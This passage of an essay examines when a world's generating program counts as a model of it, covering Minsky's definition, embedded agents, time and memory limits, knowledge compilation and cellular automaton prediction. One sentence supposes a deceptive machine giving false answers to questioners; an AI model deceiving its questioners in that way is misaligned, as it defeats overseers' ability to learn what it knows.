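# Modelling a world by answering questions about it: which criteria a world's generating program meets and which an embedded agent needs

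## What does it mean to define a model by the questions it answers?

A model of a world is something that a person, an animal or a machine can use in place of that world to find things out about it. Forecasters run equations because they cannot yet observe tomorrow's weather, and a walker reads a map before climbing a hill. Philosophers of science, computer scientists and information theorists have proposed several accounts of what makes one thing a model of another. On one account, a thing models a world if its holder can use it to answer questions about that world within some limit on time and memory.

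In a world that follows simple rules, a few lines of code can generate everything that ever happens, so whoever has the code has, in one sense, the entire world. Yet the same person may not know what is happening in that world now, what would follow if someone interfered with it or, if they live there, where in it they are. The code may answer one kind of question well and be little help with another, so whether it is a model depends on which questions count.

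### Minsky's three-place relation

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, defined a model by its use. He argued that a creature that can answer a question about an experiment without performing it has shown some knowledge about the world, and that something inside the creature must have stood in for the experiment. His definition covers anything that stands in for something else in this way. An object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B.

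The words "to the extent" make modelling a matter of degree. A* is a good model to B if its answers mostly agree with A's own answers to the questions B cares about. Minsky wrote that if A is the world, questions for A are experiments, so A's answers are the results of those experiments. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a ten-ton lorry can drive the lorry across, or she can calculate the result from the load and the strength of the girders. The calculation is a good model of the bridge for her if its result matches what would happen if the lorry were driven across.

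Minsky called the relation "inherently ternary", meaning that it holds among the model, the world and the observer and does not reduce to a relation between two of them. If a definition leaves out the observer and says that a model shares the essential features of its object, someone must still say which features are essential. A plan of London's sewers has little in common with a plan of its bus routes, and each omits nearly everything about London. The sewer engineer and the bus passenger will disagree about what is essential because they have different questions. Minsky argued that a definition without the observer is therefore either circular or ambiguous about which features are essential. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, recounts that the philosopher Leo Apostel had already proposed a four-place relation in 1960, in which a subject takes one thing as a model of another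 in view of a purpose. Minsky's version includes the purpose in the observer's interests.

To use the model A*, B also has to encode each question in a form that A* accepts and then decode the output. Minsky considered a man, M, who answers questions about the world using an inner mechanism, W*. He thought that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to divide cleanly into a part that holds all the knowledge, W*, and a remainder, M − W*, that holds only general-purpose machinery for encoding questions and decoding answers, because both tasks draw on knowledge.

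Anyone who claims that a program "contains" the answers about a world has to consider how much work is left to the decoder. If a tide table gives winter time, for example, a reader in July has to add an hour. The reader is supplying a fact about the world, which is that the clocks went forward in spring. This fact can be counted as part of the model or as part of the reader, and nothing in the table settles which. In the extreme case, a decoder could ignore A* altogether and produce the right answers on its own.

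### Resemblance and correlation

Two rival accounts are meant to define a model without referring to an observer. In the first, the resemblance account, a model has the same structure as its object. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose 1943 book Minsky cited, defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes later philosophers' more exact version. A structure is a set of objects and the relations among them, where each relation amounts to a list of the objects that stand in it. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can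 be paired one to one in a way that preserves the relations.

The correlation account uses Claude Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. On this account, a thing carries knowledge of a world if learning the thing's configuration would greatly reduce one's uncertainty about the world.

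*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that counts against defining a model by correlation. An army intercepts encrypted messages that set out its opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The army has neither that power nor the key, so it cannot use the messages to answer any question about the coming attack. A small extension makes the case count against resemblance too. Suppose the cipher pairs each message with exactly one ciphertext. Any relation among the messages, such as "this landing comes before that one", then has a counterpart among the ciphertexts, because one can list the corresponding pairs. The ciphertexts are therefore isomorphic to the plain messages, but the army still cannot answer questions with them.

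A defender of resemblance can reply that only relations someone could readily read off the ciphertexts should count. That seems right, but "readily" depends on who is reading, so resemblance still depends on an observer. Craik's own definition does too. It requires the model to work in the same way as the process "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", and aspects are under consideration only if someone considers them.

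The repair that Xu and colleagues proposed for mutual information puts the reader into the formula. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. They take the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V achieves without X, and subtract the lowest that any predictor in V achieves with X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's quantity again. If V contains only methods for processing ordinary language, the result for ciphertext is close to zero, and it rises when someone decrypts the text. Shannon's quantity cannot rise this way, because processing X cannot add to its mutual information with Y. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same measure to the difficulty of classifying texts. There, encryption leaves the mutual information between text and label unchanged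 but makes that information unusable for the given family of predictors. V plays much the same role here as B in Minsky's definition.

Both observer-free accounts also have trouble explaining why representation usually runs in only one direction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance is symmetric, while representation usually is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a photograph represents the cracks in an aircraft's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Mutual information is also symmetric, since I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). On Minsky's definition, the direction depends on which thing someone uses to answer questions about the other. The tide would be a model of Kelvin's machine only for someone who watched the sea to learn about the pulleys.

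By Minsky's test, an observer cannot make something a model just by declaring it one. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, two philosophers who think that stipulation can establish representation, gave the example of a salt shaker that stands for Madagascar because someone at dinner says it does. Critics replied that the diners still cannot learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker. Although the shaker symbolizes the island, it is useless as a model of it by Minsky's test.

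Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, divided theories of representation into "informational" ones, which stress objective relations such as similarity and isomorphism, and "functional" ones, which stress what people do with representations. He described the conflict between them as only apparent, and there is little need to choose between them here. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine gave good answers about the tide because its pulleys combined oscillations as the tide does. Such resemblance often explains why a model works, but it does not determine which questions the model has to answer.

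Minsky's definition is relative to an observer, but this doesn't make knowledge subjective. Whether a particular observer B can answer particular questions with a particular object A* is a matter of fact once all three are fixed. Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, found counterexamples to defining knowledge as resemblance or as mutual information, but still resisted defining it relative to an observer. He asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a way that any intelligent species could decode. There is such a difference, and Minsky's definition can express it, because many observers could answer questions with the artifact and hardly any could with the rock.

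Flint wanted more than this so that he could look inside a device such as a robot vacuum cleaner and tell whether it had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. He didn't want to rely on direct questions, because a deceptive machine might give false answers. The definition by questions gives him less than he wanted. An inspector who decodes the machine's internals can serve as B, but then Minsky's difficulty returns, and it may be hard to say how much of the psychology was in the machine and how much came from the inspector's decoder.

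The vaguest word in the definition is "interest", which we can replace by naming the questions. A query is a question someone asks a model about the world it models, and a query class is a set of queries of one kind, such as all predictions up to a given time. A resource bound is a limit on the time and memory for answering a query. The claim that something models a world has a definite meaning once we specify a query class and a resource bound.

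### Generating programs and embedded agents

The state of a world is its complete condition at one moment, and its history is the sequence of all its states. A generating program is one that outputs the whole history. In a deterministic world, where each state fixes the next, such a program consists of a law and an initial state, s₀. The law is a rule F that turns each state into the next, so the history is s₀, F(s₀), F(F(s₀)) and so on.

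People use "the program of the world" both for a program that holds only the world's law and for one that also holds its initial state, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. A program that holds only the law describes a family of possible histories, one for each starting state, and cannot output a particular history until someone supplies that state. For example, Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not fix where Mars is tonight. An astronomer also needs the positions and velocities of the planets on some date. A program that holds both the law and the initial state picks out a single history without further input, so the two programs differ greatly in which queries they settle.

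So far the observer could be someone outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an observer, Alexei, with Emmy, who is inside the world. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, and she is made of the same pieces as everything else in it. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant add that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and that it can reason about itself and improve itself.

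An agent smaller than its world is limited in what it can model, but the limit has to be stated carefully. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that a model of the environment in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Minsky, however, saw no paradox in a machine that has a complete model of itself. One can construct a Turing machine that prints its own full description and also carries out any other computation one likes. He did rule out a machine that continually analyses precisely what it is doing at each step, since it would never get past the first step.

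The two claims are compatible if we distinguish a program from its run. The description of a world, including the agent, may be short enough for the agent to store, even though the history it generates is far too large for the agent to follow in full. MIRI also allows for this case, in which an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very approximately.

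### Five kinds of query

Five kinds of query cover most of what anyone wants from a model of a world: state estimation, prediction, intervention, counterfactuals and self-location. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions runs from observation through intervention to counterfactuals. State estimation and prediction both belong to the observation level, and self-location lies outside the hierarchy.

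- State estimation is inferring the state of the world from partial observations, as a doctor does who works out from a temperature and a blood test what is happening in a patient's lungs.
- Prediction is saying what will happen if nobody changes anything from outside: whether, for example, the tide will cover the causeway by four o'clock.
- An intervention query concerns the effect of an imposed change to one variable or mechanism while the remaining mechanisms stay as they are. A householder who wonders whether closing a valve would stop the leak has a query of this kind.
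- A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened under some change, given what did happen. Someone took an aspirin and the headache went; would it have gone without the aspirin?
- Self-location is finding where and when in the world the asker is, which is the problem of a hiker in fog who has a perfect map and cannot find herself on it.

Not all of these questions fit Minsky's remark that questions for the world are experiments. We can check a model's answer about the tide by waiting, and its answer about the valve by closing it. We can't check its answer about the aspirin, because nobody can live through the same afternoon again without taking it. The hiker's question differs in another way, because two hikers with identical maps need different answers to it.

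A very small world makes it possible to put all five side by side. The ring world has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 and arranged in a circle, so that cell 7 is next to cell 0. Each cell holds 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes the XOR of its two neighbours' values, which is 1 if exactly one of the neighbours holds 1, and 0 otherwise. All the cells change at once. At time 0 the ring reads, from cell 0 to cell 7, 10110100. Cell 0 has cells 7 and 1 as neighbours, both hold 0, and so it becomes 0. Cell 2 has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, and so it becomes 1. Working through all eight cells gives this history:

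| Time | State (cells 0 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10110100 |
| 1 | 00110011 |
| 2 | 11111111 |
| 3 | 00000000 |

A generating program for this world takes a line or two of code. If it contains only the law, the ring could have started in any of 256 states. Adding eight bits to specify the initial state leaves only the history above. The observer sees only three adjacent cells and reads them in the direction the numbers increase. Here is one query of each kind.

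| Kind | Query about the ring world |
|---|---|
| State estimation | An observer who knows the law but not the initial state looks at cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 0 and reads 110. What do the other five cells hold? |
| Prediction | If the ring starts at 10110100 and nobody interferes, what will cell 5 hold at time 1,000? |
| Intervention | At time 1 someone reaches in, sets cell 3 to 0 and then lets the rule run on. What is the state at time 2? |
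| Counterfactual | An observer who knows only the law reads cells 2, 3 and 4 as 110 at time 0 and as 111 at time 2. Had cell 2 held 0 at time 0, with every other cell as it was, what would cell 4 have held at time 2? |
| Self-location | An observer has the whole history on paper, does not know which cells are in view or what time it is, and reads 110. Which three cells are these, and at what time? |

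## Why must the criterion limit time and memory?

If the definition had no resource bound, anyone who had the law and the initial state of the ring world could answer every prediction question about it by applying the law as many times as necessary and reading off the relevant cell. The same would be true of any deterministic world, however large. If a few lines of code generated a universe full of galaxies, anyone who had those lines would count as knowing tomorrow's weather on every planet in it, even if the calculation would outlast the Sun.

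*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses an example from arithmetic to show how odd this way of counting is. At the time, the largest known prime number was 2^43112609 − 1. Anyone could seem to beat the record by announcing "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1". The phrase picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a simple program will eventually find it and print its digits. Still, nobody would accept it as a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we can compute the digits of 2^k − 1 from k quickly, in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but know of no similarly fast method that provably finds the next prime.

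"The state of the world a billion steps from now" is a phrase of the same sort. Anyone who runs the generating program for long enough will find that state. Aaronson remarks that complexity theory, which studies the time and memory that problems require, is of little help to someone who wants to know only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of inference is. Without limits on time and memory, the criterion depends only on what the program determines, and a program with both law and initial state determines the whole history.

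### The criterion with its limits written in

The general form of the criterion adds no theory and only lists what a claim about a model has to specify. Let M be some stored data and A a procedure that takes M and a query and returns an answer. Then M and A answer a query class Q within memory s, time t and error e if, for the queries in Q, A uses at most s bits of memory (including the bits that hold M), finishes within t steps, and returns answers that differ from the true answers for the world by at most e.

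M can hold general laws, particular facts or both. *A Theory of Formalisms for Representing Knowledge* (2024) separates the two into a knowledge base and a database of observed facts, and defines query answering as deciding whether a query follows from both together. In the ring world, the rule would go into the knowledge base and the initial state into the database.

The criterion must limit both time and memory. If it limited only memory, it would admit small programs that take extremely long to run. As Aaronson notes, a machine with B bits of memory can take up to 2^B steps before it must halt or repeat itself. With 100 bits and a billion steps a second, that is about 40 trillion years. If the criterion limited only time, it would admit tables of ready-made answers too large for the universe to hold, because looking up an answer requires reading only one entry.

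The error e can mean two things. In the worst-case version, every query in Q has to meet the limits. In the average version, the limits apply to queries drawn at random from a stated distribution, and e is the share of answers that are wrong. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the ring starts at 10110100, and each query asks what some cell holds at some time from 0 to 999. A clerk with no data who always replies "0" is wrong on only 16 of the 8,000 queries, because the ring is empty from time 3 onwards. If all the queries concern times 0 to 2, the same clerk is wrong on 16 out of 24. An average error is therefore of little use until we know which queries people will ask.

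Critics have complained that complexity theory studies only the worst case. Aaronson replies that this complaint has become much less accurate since the 1980s, partly because cryptographers need problems that are hard on average. He concedes that it is hard to say what a typical instance of a problem is. Someone who uses a model in a dangerous place may also care most about rare queries, and the worst case is the safer standard for her.

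### A table and a rule

The law of the ring world can also be written as a table that lists the next state for each of the 256 possible states. Each entry takes 8 bits, so the whole table takes 2,048 bits. For a ring of n cells, the table needs 2^n entries of n bits each, while the rule stays the same length apart from the number n itself. At 400 cells, the table would need about 10^123 bits, which exceeds the cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits that Aaronson cites for any observable process.

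The table takes more memory than the rule but saves its user time. She finds the next state with one lookup, whereas someone using the rule must compute one XOR for each cell. The saving is small for a single step, because this rule is so quick to apply, but it grows if the table lists the states many steps ahead. Such a table is no bigger than the first one and no slower to consult, while applying the rule step by step takes 300,000 XORs to carry a ring of 300 cells forward a thousand steps. However, nobody could build the table for 300 cells.

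Filling in the table is precomputation, which means doing work before queries arrive so that less remains to do afterwards. Filling in the 256 entries takes 2,048 XORs, and answering one query with the rule takes 8, so the table saves work only after more than 256 queries, even if lookups take no work. More generally, a complete table saves work overall only if people ask for the same entries repeatedly. It may still be worth having when answers are urgent and there is plenty of time to prepare. For example, a harbour master can calculate the tides over the winter so that a ship's captain at the harbour mouth can look up the depth immediately.

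Lazy evaluation is the opposite policy: the user keeps the program and waits for a query, then computes only what that query requires. Suppose she wants to know what cell 1 holds at time 2. This depends only on cells 0 and 2 at time 1, which depend on cells 7, 1 and 3 at time 0. From the initial state 10110100, cell 0 at time 1 is 0 XOR 0, or 0, and cell 2 is 0 XOR 1, or 1, so the answer is 0 XOR 1, or 1. She has used three XORs instead of the sixteen needed to compute two whole states.

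Lazy evaluation matters especially to embedded agents, which may be able to store a description of their world but not work out everything it implies. Such an agent can expand only the parts of the description needed to answer a query, so it matters which queries it can answer this way and how long the answers take.

Aaronson used a lookup table to show that anyone who claims no computer could pass the Turing test has to argue about the resources it would need. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a person or a computer. Suppose that no judge ever needs more than 10^20 bits of conversation to decide. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a human-sounding next reply to each, and a computer that used the table would pass. Likewise, any finite query class has a finite table of correct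 answers, whether or not the world follows a law that anyone could discover. Without limits on time and memory, that table is a perfect model, so we learn nothing about the world from the fact that one exists.

Some philosophers go further and argue from the table that a compact, fast program that passed the test would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it passed with so little time and memory. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say that it settles which programs have minds. The argument seems more secure as a point about models. A small, fast device that answers a large class of queries correctly must exploit something about the world, whereas a table of unlimited size need not.

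### The same facts in different forms

Many other forms lie between a bare rule and a full table. Knowledge compilation means translating facts once, in advance, into a form that makes many queries quick to answer. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen ways of writing down the same facts about yes-or-no variables. They ranked the forms by how compactly they express the facts and by which queries a user can answer in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, soon overtakes any of these.

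The form in which facts are written can change how much work it takes to answer a question from them. Suppose a detective knows that a burglar came in by the door or by the window, that if he used the door the dog barked, and that if he used the window the dog barked. To work out whether the dog barked, she has to combine three statements. But she could write the same facts in a logically equivalent form, as a list of alternatives: either he used the door and the dog barked, or he used the window and the dog barked. Then she only has to notice that the dog barks in both.

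Either version is easy with three statements. With thousands, the detective who has a list of alternatives can still check them one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But for a list of conditions, no polynomial-time method can tell in general whether a simple "or" statement follows, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, and nearly all complexity theorists think it is false.

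The list of alternatives is easier to query, but it can be vastly longer. If burglars broke into twenty houses, each by the door or the window, twenty conditions express this, whereas the list of alternatives has 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. Darwiche and Marquis used a formula of this form to prove that no shorter list of alternatives is equivalent. The list of conditions is also better for some queries. It permits a polynomial-time check of whether statements would be true whatever happened, and so give no information about the world.

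The table below gives part of their map. "Yes" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "no" that none exists unless P = NP.

| Form | Can the facts all be true together? | Does an "or" statement follow? | Are they true whatever happens? | How many states fit them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | No | No | Yes | No |
| List of alternatives | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordered decision diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
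| List of every state that fits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordered decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order. It can be far smaller than either list. For example, the statement that an odd number of cells in a row of thirty hold 1 is an XOR like the ring world's rule, but with thirty inputs. Written as alternatives, it has 536,870,912 entries, one for each combination with an odd number of 1s. The flowchart needs only 59 boxes, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The order of the variables can matter just as much. A flowchart that checks whether two rows of thirty cells match can stay small if it alternates between the rows, because it doesn't have to keep track of a pair after comparing it. If it goes through the whole first row before the second, it needs over a billion boxes to keep track of what the first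 row held.

Precomputation can't always make hard queries easy. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can translate every set of conditions into a polynomial-size form that lets one check in polynomial time whether a given "or" statement follows. This holds even if the translation can take unlimited time, because the obstacle is the size of the translated form. They advise designers to decide first which queries the application needs, then pick the most compact form that answers them quickly.

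The stored data doesn't have to state any general facts. *Learning to Reason* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) gave a method that handles a class of languages for which no efficient reasoning algorithm exists when the knowledge is expressed as formulas. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) explains how examples can help. If a learner stores complete observations, she can estimate how often a statement holds from the share of observations that satisfy it. This works because the observations obey some rule, but she never has to discover the rule. In exchange, she accepts some chance of error, which is one reason the criterion includes e.

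### Logical omniscience

Formal theories of knowledge often assume that a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Jaakko Hintikka called the resulting difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. Under that assumption, anyone who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, but nobody does. The same problem arises for the person with the universe on a slip of paper, because her supposed knowledge of the weather on distant planets consists entirely of consequences she hasn't worked out.

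Aaronson proposes treating much of what we call knowledge as having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers carry the same information. Aaronson's explanation is that the questions belong to different families, multiplication and factorization, and a person can have an algorithm for one without having an algorithm for the other. The school method multiplies n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the fastest known method for factoring them takes around 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

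Families of questions are necessary because a single question is always trivial to answer in principle. Someone who knows nothing about the ring world can write two programs, one that prints 0 and one that prints 1, and one of them will give the right value for cell 5 at time 1,000. To show that she has a model, she must be able to answer the query for many cells and many times.

Aaronson raises the difficulty for his own account that the same question belongs to many families. Whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of a problem people find hard, deciding whether a large number is composite, and also of an easy one, deciding this for a large number that ends in 0. A person knows the answer only if she notices the last digit. Similarly, the query about cell 5 seems to take a thousand steps until someone sees that the ring is empty at time 3 and that the rule keeps an empty ring empty.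 Anyone making a claim about a model therefore has to specify how the query arrives and whether the user can recognize it as an easy one. Aaronson doesn't think complexity theory has solved the problem of logical omniscience in general.

### Who does the work?

Minsky's example of the inner mechanism showed that it can be hard to say how much of an answer comes from a model and how much from the person who decodes it. Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls offers a partial test. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that a waterfall can count as carrying out any computation. Physics takes each of the waterfall's possible initial states to a final state, so if we label these states in the right way, the waterfall "computes" good chess moves, for example.

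Aaronson considers someone who tries to use the waterfall to play chess. She would have to encode the board position as an initial state of the water and then decode a move from the final state. To decode it correctly, she would already have to know the right move. Aaronson conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting a waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory without the waterfall. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing, whoever is looking at it.

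Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If a problem counts as hardest whenever a polynomial-time procedure can use its answers to solve every other problem in P, then every problem in P qualifies, because the procedure can ignore the answers and solve the other problem itself. Complexity theorists therefore allowed only weaker procedures, such as ones with very little working memory. Similarly, a model's encoding and decoding have to count towards the limits on A, and they should need less computing power than answering the queries without the model.

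We can then ask how much worse the answers get if we take M away and leave the user the same time and memory. The chess player does just as well without the waterfall, but a user of the ring world does badly without the rule, because a cell can depend on its two neighbours in sixteen ways and she doesn't know which one this world follows. So the rule helps her, even though she carries out every step herself. The successor table provides the same information, with some of the computation already done. If she already has the rule, the table only saves her time, and it would be no use to her if her time were unlimited. This is another reason to put limits in the criterion, since without them we could never credit a model for the computation done in building it.

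The test's weak point is that someone can hide the answers in the encoding. Aaronson points out that factoring would be trivial if everyone wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors. He replies that stating a computational problem always includes choosing an encoding, and that if an encoding can be produced only by solving chess, the problem is partly a chess problem. This reply is sensible, but people must still judge which encodings are reasonable, and his claim about the waterfall remains a conjecture.

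### Does modelling then depend on hardware?

Someone might object that these limits make whether a program models a world depend on the computer running it. A program too slow on a laptop from 1990 may be fast enough today, and it seems strange that the same program could become a model of the weather because it runs on a faster computer.

Complexity theory removes part of this worry. Giving a machine a second memory tape doesn't change whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time, and neither do most choices about how to write the input in bits. We can also describe polynomial time without mentioning machines. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed axioms for efficiently computable functions, for example that applying one efficient function to the result of another is also efficient. The smallest class of functions that satisfies a version of these axioms is the class computable in polynomial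 time. Faster computers also help little with exponential problems. If a query about a ring of n cells takes 2^n steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more cell in the same time.

The line between polynomial and exponential time is an imperfect guide to which problems computers can solve in practice. Quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method on an ordinary computer. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential but much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. Aaronson answers that algorithms like these rarely turn up, though he thinks the reason they are rare is a question for philosophers.

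A more serious limitation is that these terms describe growth across a family of worlds, such as rings of every size. The eight-cell ring is a single world, so any query about it takes some fixed number of steps, which counts as polynomial however large it is. Aaronson gives the example of ordinary chess, where perfect play might take around 10^60 steps but is formally easy because the board never gets bigger. He replies that results about growth usually do explain what happens at the sizes people care about. An agent with one world and a deadline still needs to know the actual number of steps, and for such an agent the speed of its hardware does matter.

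So the objection is partly right, but Minsky's "to the extent that" already allows for it, because an observer's computer affects how far she can use a model. If forecasters need a month to solve the equations of the atmosphere, they can explain last week's storm but cannot warn anyone about the next one. With a faster computer they can do both. An agent inside the world it predicts is more limited than this example might suggest, because its own computing is one of the events that must happen in that world.

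## Can the program predict what happens next?

A generating program answers prediction questions most directly, because a user who has both the law and the initial state can run it. But running it means updating every relevant cell at every step, so it matters whether another calculation would give the same answer with less work.

### A shortcut for the ring world's rule

Suppose the ring world had an endless line of cells instead of a ring of eight, and each cell still took the XOR of its two neighbours at every step. A cell's value after t steps would depend on two cells one step earlier, three cells the step before that, and so on back to t + 1 cells at the start. Someone who works forwards from the start and skips every cell that cannot affect the answer makes t updates for the first step, t − 1 for the second, and so on down to one for the last, or t(t + 1)/2 in total. For 2^20 steps,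 just over a million, that is about 5.5 × 10^11 updates.

She can avoid almost all of this work. Write x(i) for what cell i holds at the start. After one step, the cell to the left of cell i holds x(i − 2) XOR x(i), and the cell to its right holds x(i) XOR x(i + 2). At the second step, cell i takes the XOR of these two values. Since x(i) appears twice, and anything XORed with itself gives 0, what remains is x(i − 2) XOR x(i + 2). So two steps of the rule amount to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. By the same cancellation, two of these double steps amount to one step with neighbours four places away. After 2^k steps, cell i holds

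x(i − 2^k) XOR x(i + 2^k)

For 2^20 steps, she looks up two starting cells and takes one XOR.

Numbers of steps that aren't powers of two take a little more work. A thousand is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so she can get there in six jumps. Each jump doubles the number of cells she has to look up, so she needs 64 lookups, while direct simulation takes 500,500 updates.

After four steps, each cell holds the XOR of the initial values four places to its left and four places to its right. On the eight-cell ring these are the same cell, so the XOR is 0 and the ring is empty by time 4 whatever its initial state. Someone whose program contains only the law can therefore answer every prediction query about time 4 or later.

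The ring world's rule is number 90 in Stephen Wolfram's numbering of the 256 elementary cellular automata, the rules for a line of two-valued cells in which each cell responds to its own value and those of its two neighbours. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld list it among eight "additive" rules, which only take the XOR of some of their inputs. Unlike most rules, an additive rule lets the user work out what each starting 1 would do on its own and XOR the results together.

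### Rule 110 and P-completeness

Rule 110 looks hardly more complicated. A cell that is 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a cell that is 1 stays 1 unless both neighbours are also 1. Simulating one cell directly for t steps takes up to t² updates. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting this automaton is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports.

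In the prediction problem, the user gets a row of starting cells and a number of steps, t, and has to predict what a given cell will hold after t steps. The problem is in P, since t² updates are enough to solve it. A problem in P is P-complete if a weak procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. These are the hardest problems in P, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of P.

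The circuit value problem, which is P-complete, is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its diagram and inputs. To show that predicting an automaton is equally hard, a mathematician can find patterns of cells that behave as wires and gates, then lay out the circuit in the starting row so that the automaton evaluates it by running. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for two automata in which each cell's next state depends on the majority state among neighbouring cells, and *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* does it for models of a fluid in which particles hop about a grid and collide.

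"Fast" here means fast on a parallel computer. The class NC contains the problems that a reasonable number of processors working together can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. For example, processors can XOR a million bits in 20 rounds by XORing them in pairs, then XORing the results in pairs, and so on. Prediction for rule 90 is in NC because it reduces to an XOR of this kind. Prediction for rule 110 is P-complete, so if it were in NC, all of P would be too. Most complexity theorists think that not all of P is in NC. If they are right, no shortcut for rule 110 is as good as the one for rule 90.

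This is far from a proof that rule 110 has no shortcuts. A method that predicted t steps in √t rounds would cut a million rounds to a thousand without putting rule 110 in NC. For lattice gases, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* uses a stricter version of the theory to argue that parallel time must grow at least as fast as √t, unless another conjecture about complexity classes fails. Even that bound doesn't rule out predicting t steps in far fewer than t rounds. P-completeness also concerns the worst case, and some starting rows are easy to predict. Under rule 110, for example, a row of 0s never changes.

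A P-complete automaton can still have a large shortcut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* describes automata that imitate a Turing machine so slowly that they take n^k steps to reproduce n of the machine's steps, yet their prediction problems are still P-complete. If the starting row contains one such machine and the user recognizes it, she can run the machine directly, without the delays. With k = 3, she would replace a million steps of the automaton with a hundred steps of the machine.

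Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it infers from this that one must simulate each step in sequence "without shortcuts". Turing-completeness doesn't even guarantee P-completeness. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can carry out any computation but not efficiently, assuming that P contains problems that a certain kind of machine with very little memory cannot solve.

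It is also hard to tell by looking at a rule whether its prediction problem is in NC or P-complete. In a "freezing" automaton, cells can change in only one direction, such as from 0 to 1 and never back. Prediction is in NC for every one-dimensional freezing automaton, but *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) shows that prediction is P-complete for a two-dimensional automaton built from one of these one-dimensional rules.

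All these results concern a stated time. A user might instead ask whether a pattern will ever appear. *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) contrasts prediction with a reachability problem of this kind, which is undecidable for some automata, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every initial state. A user who has the law and the initial state can run the program and may see the pattern appear, but if it hasn't appeared yet, she may never learn whether it will. Whether a pattern appears by time t and whether it ever appears therefore belong in different query classes.

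### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram had gone further. Based on numerical experiments, he proposed that most automata with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, which means that finding the state after t steps requires running the automaton for t steps or doing an equally complex computation. He thought that irreducible systems were common in nature and that this explained why physicists struggle to model complex systems.

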